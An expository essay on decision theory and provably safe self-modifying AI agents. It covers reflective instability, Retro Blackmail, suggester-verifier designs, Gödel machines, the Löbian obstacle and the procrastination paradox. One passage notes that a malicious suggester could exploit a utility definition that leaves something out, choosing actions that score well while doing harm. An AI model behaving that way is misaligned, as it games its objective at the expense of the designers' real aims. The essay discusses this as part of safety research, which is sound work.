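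The agent has the same preferences at time 3 as at time 1, but its choice can cause different things. At any moment, a causal agent holds fixed everything that its present choice can't influence, so it has a reason to arrange its responses to later predictions and copies but no reason to correct for earlier ones. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal agent at time t would turn itself into an agent that permanently judges its options by what a choice at time t could have caused. This successor would do well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t, but badly in those that began before t.

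Soares and Fallenstein argue that the restriction can harm an agent even though most of its problems lie in its future, because anyone who has its original source code can set up a problem that began in its past. In their example, Retro Blackmail, a researcher has obtained the original code of a wealthy artificial agent and can use it to predict the agent perfectly. The researcher can also release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to have it switched off. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only when confident that the agent will pay. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay, after the code is stolen but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

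The causal agent declines this chance to rewrite itself, although it seems that it ought to accept. The researcher would foresee the rewrite by studying the original code, and would leave the virus alone. But the agent reasons that nothing it does now can alter the old code, so it treats the probability q that the researcher releases the virus as fixed. If it stays willing to pay, it expects to lose 100q million dollars. If it rewrites itself to refuse, it expects to lose 150q million, so the rewrite appears to carry an expected loss of 50q million. The researcher foresees this reasoning too, releases the virus and collects the money. If the agent is certain that the virus is coming, it would even pay $49 million to avoid receiving the patch.

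By causal reasoning, even a rewrite in the agent's first second would come too late, because the original code already exists when the agent makes its first decision. Only the designers' choices cause that code to be what it is, so the designers can't leave this flaw for the agent to repair.

The example depends on the researcher using the old code. If the researcher inspected the current version, the rewrite would affect their decision, so the causal agent would rewrite itself. The method of prediction may also matter. If the researcher predicts by simulating the agent completely, the agent has to consider that it might be the simulation. In the simulation, its choice would cause the researcher's decision, so it has a causal reason to refuse if it cares about the real agent's money. It has no such reason if the researcher predicts by proving a theorem about the code.

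Such problems can arise even when prediction is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an artificial agent could face one with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and might foresee its choice 90% of the time. With the payoffs above and an opponent that matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, agents that cooperate average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and agents that defect average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

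### Why evidential agents would also rewrite themselves

Evidential agents cooperate with their copies and take one box in Newcomb's problem, but in other problems they would pay to become a different kind of agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who predicts the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The message explains all this.

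An evidential agent that receives the message pays, because conditional on paying there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas conditional on refusing there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An agent that pays will receive the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars. An agent that refuses loses money only if there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million dollars. An evidential agent that anticipated the scheme would therefore pay up to $99.6 million to become one that refuses.

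Causal and evidential agents both choose badly in counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for 10, and on tails it gives the agent 100, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45, and being one that refuses is worth 0. Once the agent has seen heads, paying loses 10 and is neither a cause nor evidence of any gain, since the agent already knows that the coin did not land tails. Both kinds of agent therefore refuse, although before the toss either would have paid up to 45 to become an agent that pays.

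The evidential agent's later self disagrees with its earlier self because it ignores the possibilities that its observation has ruled out. Soares and Fallenstein propose that an agent should instead select a whole policy, in effect before making its observation, and then follow it. Such an agent pays on heads without rewriting itself. Selecting policies doesn't solve Retro Blackmail if the agent still evaluates them causally. To solve that, the agent also has to treat its choice as determining what every instance of its decision algorithm does, including the one in the researcher's prediction. Updateless decision theory combines these two ideas, and Demski and colleagues study several versions of it. In 2014, though, nobody had a satisfactory formal account of the second idea.

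### Whether a theory fails if its followers abandon it

An agent that follows causal decision theory will stop following it if it expects to meet Newcomb's predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe the theory as "unstable under reflection", and Yudkowsky and others have treated this instability as a sign that the theory is wrong. Their complaint assumes a standard of success. *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay by a critic of that theory, summarises the standard as judging how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. People who take one box generally leave with more money than people who take two, so by this standard taking one box is rational.

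A rule's instability does not by itself show that the rule is wrong, because someone can always pay an agent to abandon a sound one. If an eccentric gave a million dollars to everyone who installed a faulty routine for addition, a sensible agent would install it, and its sums would still come out wrong. Many philosophers therefore distinguish which act is right from which disposition is best to have. William MacAskill, for instance, has pointed out that a causal decision theorist can say both that defecting is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be.

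Newcomb's predictor differs from the eccentric in that it rewards agents for what they would do with the boxes, however they reach the decision. A causal agent could therefore qualify by taking one box, whereas no one can qualify for the eccentric's prize by adding correctly.

The separation of acts from dispositions is also harder to accept when we consider one agent over time. The agent with the unfinished task disagrees with its later self because the two want different things, and neither has to be mistaken. The causal agent wants the same thing at time 1 and time 3, yet at time 1 it would give something up to stop its later self from choosing as it will. Opponents of the separation argue that an agent is a set of decisions with a common purpose, and that good advice shouldn't make those decisions conflict. A causal theorist can reply that circumstances have changed. At time 1 the agent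 could influence what both players did, but at time 3 it can influence only one of them, so it can consistently want the constraint at time 1 and see no point in it at time 3.

The alternative has drawbacks too. An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging hands over 10 when it knows it will get nothing back. It also needs to know which earlier standpoint to decide from, and the answer can change what it does. Suppose that, at a still earlier time, the agent thought it equally likely to meet this predictor or a contrary one, which also asks for 10 on heads but on tails gives 100 only to agents that would have refused. Agents that pay average 45 with the first predictor and −5 with the second, while agents that refuse average 0 and 50. From the earlier standpoint, paying is worth 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × (−5) = 20 and refusing is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25, so the agent should refuse, even after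 learning which predictor it has met.

Some of the disagreement may be about words. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks the two camps differ over what decision theory is for and what "right" means. Someone designing an agent naturally compares whole policies, while someone advising a person already standing in front of the boxes compares acts. But the dispute is also practical, because the copies at time 3 have to act, and the two approaches recommend different acts.

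Both camps accept the rewrite at time 1, and both would let a causal agent change itself before Newcomb's predictor examines it. In these cases, ranking the rewrite by expected utility gives the right answer without any further rule. The camps disagree about cases where someone has already made the prediction, and Fallenstein and Soares's equation doesn't decide between them. It uses the probability of each next observation if the agent takes a given action, and the camps interpret that "if" differently. If one counts only what the rewrite causes, the probability that the virus appears in Retro Blackmail is q whether or not the agent rewrites itself. If one counts every instance of the agent's algorithm as making the same choice, the probability is 0 with the rewrite and 1 without it. The same disagreement affects the choice between one box and two, which involves no rewriting. An agent can't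 be relied on to resolve it by improving itself, since it would judge the improvement using its present interpretation of "if".

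## Approving a successor whose actions cannot be worked out in advance

In Fallenstein and Soares's equation, the value of a rewrite depends on π′(o′), the action the successor will take after observing o′. The delivery robot could learn what a simple driving program does by running it, but a program worth installing may choose its actions better than the robot can.

### The Vingean principle

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if an agent could check what its successor would do in every scenario, it would already know all of the successor's choices, and the successor would be no smarter. An agent that builds a smarter successor therefore has to judge it without working out each of its actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had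 emphasised how hard it is for people to predict machines smarter than themselves.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Programmers who want a superhuman chess program therefore have to give up predicting its exact moves, but the stronger the program is, the more confident they can be that it will win.

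A reader of that entry objected that one could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, given enough time. This is true, so the principle is about limited resources. An agent that could run all of its successor's calculations before the successor had to act would need at least as much computing power as the successor. It would probably need much more, because it would have to cover every observation the successor might make, while the successor responds only to the one it does make. For the same reason, even an agent that leaves its code alone may be unable to work out today everything it will decide tomorrow.

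Some standard planning methods do not account for this limit. Backwards induction, for example, finds the best action at the last choice in a sequence and works back to the present, so the planner has already solved its successor's problems. Fallenstein and Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the same criticism of expected-utility maximisation as a model of rational agents, according to the institute's announcement *New report*.

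An agent that ranks rewrites by proving things about their expected utility doesn't need to work out its successor's actions in advance, because a proof can cover all of those actions without identifying any of them. For example, a robot might find a speed limiter in its successor's code and use it to prove that the successor will never exceed 30 kilometres an hour, whatever it observes. Arbital expresses this as a rule that the successor's observations, internal state and actions should appear only inside quantifiers, which are logical phrases such as "for every observation".

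It is easy to prove that a system obeys a simple rule such as a speed limit. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone, which existing methods could show to obey certain rules of engagement, with an AI general that has to run a whole war. The general is useful because it finds strategies nobody expected, so restricting it to a short list of permitted actions would defeat its purpose. One would want to prove instead that it makes good decisions, which is feasible only if something in its design guarantees that it does.

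### An untrusted suggester and a simple verifier

Fallenstein and Soares propose a design that offers such a guarantee. It has three parts: a fallback policy, which specifies a default action f(o) for every observation o, a suggester, and a verifier. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes the suggester as sophisticated, untrusted code and the verifier as simple, trustworthy code. The agent chooses its action as follows.

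1. The suggester receives the observation o and looks for an action a that improves on f(o). It returns either an error or the action a, together with a formal proof that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
2. The verifier checks whether each line of the proof follows by the rules of a fixed formal theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.
3. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise it takes f(o).

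The inequality in the first step is the "target theorem". Finding a proof of it may take great ingenuity, but checking one is routine, so the verifier can be much simpler than the suggester. Unlike EU, the suggester and the fallback policy must be runnable programs.

Suppose the fallback action is worth 0.55. If the suggester proves that an action worth 0.7 is at least as good as the fallback, the agent gets 0.7. If the suggester fails, the agent gets 0.55. If a faulty or malicious suggester recommends an action worth 0.3, the target theorem for that action is false. As long as everything provable in T is true, no valid proof of it exists, so the verifier rejects the proposal and the agent gets 0.55. The agent therefore does at least as well as its fallback policy whatever the suggester proposes.

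Fallenstein and Soares connect this to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of building a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The fallback can be to do nothing, which is unlikely to destroy the world. The designers hope the suggester they choose will do better, but they do not have to rely on it for safety.

The guarantee covers only the action that the agent takes, not anything the suggester might do while it is running. It also depends on the definition of EU. If the definition leaves out something the designers care about, a malicious suggester can look for actions that score well and do harm.

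The design also misses improvements, because it rejects even an excellent action if the suggester cannot find a proof or if no proof exists. Moser and colleagues show that any automatic gate that always reaches a verdict must miss some improvements. They construct a candidate program that looks up the gate's verdict on itself, then gives the wrong answer if the gate accepted it and the right answer if the gate rejected it. A gate that never accepts a bad program must reject this one, even though the rejected program works correctly. Asking the gate only to pick one good candidate from a list does not help, because the list can include a candidate of the same kind.

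### Three conditions for a successor of the same design

Suppose action a replaces the agent with a successor that has its own suggester, verifier and fallback policy f′. The present suggester has to prove the target theorem for a without predicting what the successor's suggester will propose. Fallenstein and Soares show that it can do so if T proves three statements.

One is the equation for a rewrite:

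EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

This identifies a as an action that leads to the successor's policy π′. Another compares the two fallback policies:

P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

Its left-hand side is what the rewrite would be worth if the successor ignored its suggester and always took its own fallback action. The inequality requires this to be at least as good as the old fallback. The remaining statement is that the successor never does worse than its own fallback:

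EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)) for every observation o′

Replacing each of the successor's actual actions in the equation with its fallback action cannot raise the total. The resulting total is the left-hand side of the comparison between fallbacks, so it is at least EU(o, f(o)). Hence EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), which is the target theorem.

Suppose the old fallback is worth 0.55 and the successor is equally likely to observe rain or a dry road, with no chance of a breakdown. The successor's fallback action is worth 0.5 in rain and 0.7 on a dry road, for an average of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6. Let x and y be the values of the actions it will actually take in rain and on a dry road.

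| Next observation | Probability | Successor's fallback | Successor's actual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 0.5 | x, at least 0.5 |
| Dry | 0.5 | 0.7 | y, at least 0.7 |
| Expected utility | | 0.6 | at least 0.6 |

The robot does not know x or y, but it knows that the rewrite is worth at least 0.6 and the old fallback is worth 0.55, so it can approve the successor. The successor may find actions worth 0.8 and 0.9, for an average of 0.85, but the robot doesn't need to foresee them.

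The comparison uses the new fallback's average value, so the fallback can do badly in some situations. The robot could also tolerate some risk of a breakdown during installation. If a breakdown is worth 0, the rewrite still qualifies when the probability of a breakdown is at most 1/12, or about 0.083. But if the new fallback were worth only 0.3 in rain, its average would fall to 0.5, and the robot could not use this proof to approve the successor, even if the successor's suggester would always have found something better.

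The robot thus has to predict the successor's fallback policy in some detail, but that policy can be much simpler than the successor as a whole. The proof covers the rest of the successor's behaviour only with the phrase "for every observation", as the Vingean principle requires.

This method gives a lower bound on a successor's value but does not fully rank successors by expected utility. If two successors have equally good fallbacks but one has a much better suggester, the proof gives the robot no reason to prefer that one. The robot's present suggester chooses between them and can use any rule of thumb, since the verifier only has to confirm that the chosen successor is good enough.

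The bound can rise over a series of rewrites. A successor whose fallback is worth 0.6 will hold its own replacements to a higher standard than the robot did. Kumar and Fallenstein allow for this in their account of a safe agent, which could raise its minimum required utility over time.

### Trusting proofs that do not exist yet

Reading the successor's code gives the agent part of the proof that the successor never does worse than its own fallback. Suppose the successor's verifier uses a theory T′. From the code, the agent can prove in T that after any observation, the successor either takes its fallback action, in which case it does no worse than its fallback, or takes an action for which T′ proves the target theorem.

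In the latter case, the agent knows that the target theorem is provable in T′, but it needs to know that the theorem is true. Fallenstein and Soares therefore add an assumption, which T must be able to prove for every property φ that one can express in the language of set theory:

for every number n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)

There are finitely many observations and actions, so one can number them and let φ stand for the property "this action is at least as good as the fallback after this observation". With this assumption, the target theorem is true whenever the successor acts on a proof of it, and the claim about the successor follows.

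The argument depends on the assumption that the agent cannot work out its successor's actions in advance. When the agent's own suggester produces a proof, the verifier can check it line by line. The successor's proofs do not exist yet, and the agent doesn't know which actions they will support, so it has to accept all of them in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) identifies this as what makes delegation harder than acting, since an agent that delegates has to affirm the correctness of any judgement the second agent might make, rather than consider a single judgement about its own action.

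That paper mentions that the problem can be avoided by letting the second agent search for proofs but not act, while the first agent checks each proof as it arrives. This may be a good way to use a clever assistant, but it doesn't help a robot replace itself, because the old robot would have to remain in charge.

Fallenstein and Soares rely on a similar assumption when they recommend the design. They argue that the agent does at least as well as its fallback as long as the theorems of T are true. Most mathematicians would accept that the theorems of ZFC are true without expecting ZFC to prove it. The agent, however, has to make the argument within T. If the successor uses the same theory as the agent, a consistent T cannot prove the assumption it needs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

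### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes an earlier design with much the same structure. A Gödel machine is a computer whose initial software has two parts. A problem solver, such as an ordinary learning algorithm, deals with the environment, and a proof searcher looks for ways to improve the software. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment.

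The proof searcher looks for a program, switchprog, and a proof that running it at a certain time will yield higher utility than keeping the present code. Checking the proof and switching may take a while, so the proof must be about a time the machine has not yet passed. If the machine finds such a proof soon enough, it runs switchprog, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

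The machine searches for proofs by running many short programs that generate them, giving each one time in proportion to its initial probability. In phase i, a program with probability P runs for up to 2^i × P steps, if that is at least one. A program with probability 1/8 therefore gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5. The machine can later replace this procedure with a faster one if it can prove that the switch is worthwhile.

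Such a proof doesn't need exact utilities. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine may take a moment and save time for as long as the machine runs. The machine can prove that this is worth doing without calculating its total future utility. Schmidhuber also argues that the machine doesn't need a second program to supervise changes to the proof searcher, or a third to supervise the second. The utility of a rewrite includes the effects of all the later rewrites it makes possible, so a proof that the rewrite is beneficial already takes them into account.

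Schmidhuber's main theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. Leaving the code as it is means continuing the search, so the utility of waiting already includes the benefit of any better rewrite the search would find. Schmidhuber calls the rewrites the machine makes "globally optimal", but the new program isn't necessarily the best possible one, since the machine only makes changes it can prove are improvements.

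The parts of the two designs correspond closely.

| Suggester-verifier agent | Gödel machine |
|---|---|
| Suggester | Proof searcher |
| Verifier | Routine that checks for a target theorem |
| Theory T | Axioms in the initial software |
| Proposed action | Running switchprog |
| Fallback action | Keeping the present code and continuing the search |

If inaction counts as a rewrite into an identical agent, the Gödel machine's fallback is to rewrite itself into a Gödel machine with the same fallback, and so on endlessly. The fallback is then as hard to predict as any other successor. The robot in the example could compare its rewrite with a known value of 0.55, but a Gödel machine has to compare its rewrite with the value of continuing to search, which depends on what it will find. It would have to show that this value is not too high, and Fallenstein and Soares think it will rarely be able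 to, partly because it cannot rule out a lucky contradiction in its own logic. Schmidhuber's relaxed version of the machine has to prove only that a rewrite is at least as good as continuing, but it faces the same difficulty because it still has to show that continuing would not be better.

The difficulty disappears when delay loses enough reward. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine gets the greatest possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial problem solver begins with a long preparatory calculation. A short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the calculation and start pressing the lever, because nothing it might discover later could yield more reward than doing so, and each step of delay loses some.

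In another of Schmidhuber's examples, it is eight in the evening, an agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at half past. The agent will go hungry if it doesn't leave soon, so it can justify a small change to its plans, which is to set off for the supermarket now and work out the details of the route later. He expects that the benefit of a limited rewrite will often be easier to prove than that of a total one.

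### Whether an agent could rely on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares admit that it is unrealistic for an agent to reason about its environment through formal logic, even though their model allows uncertainty about which environment the agent is in. The robot cannot deduce the condition of tomorrow's roads from the axioms of set theory, but it can prove that a rewrite is good according to its own model of the roads, which is built into the definition of EU. If the successor's fallback action on a dry road is actually worth 0.4 and the model puts it at 0.7, the proof will still be valid, but the successor may do worse than the old fallback.

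Schmidhuber is less troubled by uncertainty. He would give the machine the usual axioms of probability theory, and he notes that researchers regularly prove theorems about learning in random environments. For unreliable hardware, he suggests replacing theorems that are certainly true with statements that are true with a given probability. These measures let a machine reason correctly from its assumptions about the environment, but those assumptions may still be wrong.

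Fallenstein and Soares give two reasons for starting with logic anyway. First, a successor's source code is a precise object, so logic suits it much better than it suits the weather, and an agent that wants to be extremely confident about some property of that code will probably use some form of formal proof. People already do this for critical software such as autopilots. Second, they expect many of the same difficulties to arise in systems that don't use proofs. In their later report, as MIRI summarises it, they accept that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs but call logic the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

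The design has also proved laborious to build. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) developed tools for computer-checked proofs about systems that can replace themselves, including the part that does the replacing, while always keeping some safety property. They then tried to build a suggester-verifier agent in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The agent was meant to rewrite itself into a provably safe agent of the same design, where "safe" might mean that a particular robot survives. The suggester's proofs had to include definitions of Botworld and the utility function, and the time needed to process the definitions grew faster than their number. By 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had a partial proof of correctness and estimated that finishing it would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the underlying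 tools.

Some later designs require statistical evidence of improvement instead of a proof, as in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Others still require a proof but get help in finding it. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that self-modifying programs have become manageable because proof checkers now work at scale and language models can propose changes along with the proofs, so only the small checker needs to be trustworthy.

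Amin's working example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs and lets them change its rules. The checker accepts a change that makes a number followed by other numbers mean multiplication, so that "2 3 4" gives 24, because the change comes with a proof that it only extends the old rules. For example, 1 + 2 still gives 3. The checker refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. In some versions, a program can also change the standard that the checker applies, but only if a further checker one level up approves.

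Amin's checker enforces a much narrower property than expected utility. It ensures that a change does not disturb what already worked, but it does not check whether the change is useful. Proving that a new driving program is worth at least 0.55 would require a formal definition of good driving and a formal model of the roads, which better proof-finding would not provide. Kumar and Fallenstein argued similarly in 2017 that proofs about AI systems in general were premature because nobody had yet clearly specified what the systems were supposed to do.

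## Two failures of self-trust in proof-based agents

The suggester-verifier agent can approve a successor that shares its design only by assuming that whatever the successor's theory proves is true. If the successor keeps the agent's current theory T, the agent is assuming that its own theory is reliable. Two theorems of mathematical logic explain why it can't safely make that assumption.

### What a theory can prove about itself

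A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a simple program can check it. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the whole numbers, and ZFC is much stronger. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can prove falsehoods.

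Kurt Gödel found a way to encode statements and proofs as numbers. "T proves φ" then becomes a statement about numbers, which T can express if it includes arithmetic. Gödel also showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "T does not prove this sentence". If T proved G, the proof could be checked in T, so T would also prove that T proves G, which contradicts G. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G, so G is true. This argument can be carried out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

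The logician Leon Henkin later asked about the opposite sort of sentence, one that asserts its own provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) recounts how Martin Löb's answer led to the theorem behind the earlier example, in which an agent took five dollars instead of ten. Löb's theorem states that whenever T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", T also proves φ. The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

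1. If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because it can check the proof.
2. From L, together with the fact that T proves L, T can derive φ. So if T proves L, T proves φ.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
4. Combining this with the supposition, T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
5. That sentence is L, so T has proved L. By step 2, T also proves φ.

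*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains why this is surprising. Someone who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true may still want to claim that if T proves it, it is true. But if T could prove that modest claim, T would also prove the conjecture, even if the conjecture were false. The paper's main result is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. This version matters to anyone who hopes that the limits on a real machine's proof search remove the problem.

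Little in the theorem's proof is specific to mathematics. Ahrenbach shows that it needs only a self-referential sentence such as L and three properties of provability that make the steps above work. One can replace "T proves" with "the agent knows" and check whether knowledge has the same properties. It has them in the most widely used formal logic of knowledge, which also has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agents in this logic can form self-referential sentences, as people can, it follows that they know every statement. Ahrenbach argues that this refutes the logic as a description of human-like agents, and offers two weaker sets of axioms.

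### The Löbian obstacle

One can write down a theory T that extends ZFC and includes, for every property φ, the axiom the agent wants, "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". When φ(n) is the false statement 0 = 1, the axiom becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent. T therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

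An agent that used this theory would have a useless verifier. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ(n) for every n and every φ, including the property "this action is at least as good as the fallback". Fallenstein and Soares point out that T would then prove the successor's fallback policy to be the worst of all possible policies. The delivery robot's new fallback action was worth 0.5 in rain, but T would prove that driving into a river is at least as good, and the verifier would accept the proof because every line follows by the rules.

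The cautious alternative is to use plain ZFC, which most mathematicians believe to be consistent. ZFC does not prove the axiom, so the robot can't complete its argument for the rewrite. The robot can read in its successor's code that the successor will act only on ZFC proofs or take a fallback worth 0.6 on average. But it can't conclude that the rewrite is worth at least 0.6, or even the 0.55 of its old fallback, because ZFC can't prove that the successor will never find a valid proof of something false. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this obstacle in their 2013 paper on tiling agents. It also prevents the robot from approving an exact copy of itself.

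The robot could still approve a successor that had no suggester and always took the new fallback action, because the value of that policy doesn't depend on anyone's proofs. So an agent of this kind can replace itself with a simple fixed program but not with a reasoner like itself, which is roughly the opposite of what its designers want.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a forum post that introduces the 2013 paper, explains that the agent should demand a proof to avoid adding a separate chance of disaster with every rewrite, not to gain a feeling of absolute safety. If each rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of ending badly, the chance of at least one bad outcome in a thousand rewrites would be about 63%. A proof about the successor's code could remove much of that risk.

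### A program that must accept chocolate

A toy problem by the forum user cousin_it, in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, shows the obstacle without probabilities or utilities. Someone asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can see, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes, every successor those programs accept says yes, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. To keep the problem simple, X can find out whether any given statement has a proof in PA.

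Two simple programs are winners: one takes the chocolate and refuses all successors, and the other accepts only exact copies of itself. The first can never improve, and the second would refuse a copy with a single harmless change. The natural alternative is a program that accepts Y whenever PA proves that Y is a winner. This program is a winner as long as PA is sound, but it does not accept itself as a successor.

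To see why, suppose PA proved that this program is a winner. PA would then prove that the program accepts only winners, and therefore that every program PA proves to be a winner is one. Now take a program that refuses chocolate. PA can prove that it is a loser, so PA could conclude that no PA proof shows it to be a winner. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if there is something PA doesn't prove, PA is consistent. PA would therefore have proved its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

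A first attempted fix loosens X's criterion, so that X accepts Y exactly when PA proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, but it also accepts every program that refuses chocolate. By the definition of a winner, if X accepts Y, then X can be a winner only if Y is. PA can prove this, so it proves that if the quoted statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the statement itself, whatever Y is.

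The post's solution counts how many steps a program takes to lose: one if it refuses chocolate, two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. Since X always takes the chocolate, it doesn't lose in one step, and if PA is sound, neither does any successor it accepts. Therefore X doesn't lose in two steps, so its successors don't either, and the same argument extends to any number of steps.

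| X accepts Y if | Accepts an exact copy of itself | Accepts a program that refuses chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | No |
| Y has the same source code as X | Yes | No |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | No | No |
| PA proves that Y is a winner if X is | Yes | Yes |
| PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | No |

*Working through a small tiling result*, a post from 2025, changes the definition of a good program instead. Under the new definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts can be proved good in the same sense. A program that accepts only successors it can prove good now meets the definition almost trivially, because each successor it accepts comes with a proof. PA can verify this, so the program accepts itself. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. But it refuses a slightly more permissive program,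 which accepts a successor if it finds a proof that a proof of the successor's goodness exists.

Neither solution gives an expected-utility agent quite what it needs. The agent can know that every later version will have a proof that its successor is good, but it can't conclude that the successors are good unless it trusts those proofs. A person who believes that PA is sound can draw that conclusion from outside the system, but the robot has to draw it from inside to put a number such as 0.6 on the rewrite. Both solutions avoid this step by giving the program a special test for successors, separate from its answer about chocolate, but the ordinary-action view was supposed to make such tests unnecessary.

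### The button that nobody presses

An agent's trust in its successors can also cause a failure, which matters if a designer tries to fix distrust by finding a way past Gödel and Löb. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code.

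The agent reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have found a proof that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so waiting does no harm, and it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Strotz's consumer also put things off for ever, but because the consumer's preferences changed from day to day. This agent's preferences stay the same, and it errs by believing at each step that a later self will act.

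The agent can't detect the error from the equation for the value of a rewrite. Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the successor's next action is worth. If every successor waits, the value V of waiting only has to satisfy V = V, which is true for every number. The true value is 0, but the agent can believe it is 1 without contradicting the equation at any step.

The argument needs an agent that trusts its successor's reasoning, but that reasoning need not consist of proofs in ZFC or any other theory. The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* rebuilds the argument with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that use it. Agent number i must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that some later agent will press it. Otherwise, agent i may press or not.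 If the probability that agent i or a later agent presses were below 1, the probability for the later agents alone would also be below 1. Agent i would then have to press, which would make the first probability 1, a contradiction. So at every step, the oracle must give probability 1 that the current agent or a later one will press. But nothing determines which agent does it, so the oracle can consistently answer that the button will be pressed and that each individual agent will not press it.

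Some readers of that post found the paradox hard to take seriously, since it requires infinitely many steps. If there were a last step, the final agent would have no successor to rely on and would press the button. A commenter made the more general point that the agents have shown that each step leads to the next, but not that the chain ends. The reply was that even when time is unlimited, a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a system that fails to reach this conclusion doesn't capture how people reason about such cases.

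Discounting also removes the paradox in this simple form. If each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9, the equation for an agent that always waits becomes V = 0.9V, whose only solution is V = 0. The agent can no longer assign a positive value to always waiting, so it presses at once. But discounting may not suit the agent's goals. One participant in the same discussion asked whether there is any length of time such that a wonderful civilisation that lasted that long and then died would be almost as good as one that continued indefinitely. If someone answers no, late events never become negligible for their goal, and discounting would misrepresent it.

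### Why the distrustful agent presses the button

Which of the two failures occurs depends on whether the agent has the axiom "whatever T proves is true". In a suggester-verifier version of the button problem, pressing the button is the fallback action, and the suggester may recommend waiting if it can prove that waiting is at least as good. With the axiom, the suggester can prove this, and the agent procrastinates. With plain ZFC, the agent can't trust its successor's proofs, so the suggester fails and the agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way in which ZFC solves the procrastination paradox.

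The ZFC-based agent presses the button because it finds no proof that waiting is harmless, not because it is especially wise. Waiting one step would in fact be harmless, since its successor would also fail to find a proof and would press the button. But ZFC can't prove this. If it could, the suggester might find the proof, and then the agent and all its successors would wait. The statement that waiting is harmless is true only because the agent can't prove it, much as Gödel's sentence is true only because T doesn't prove it.

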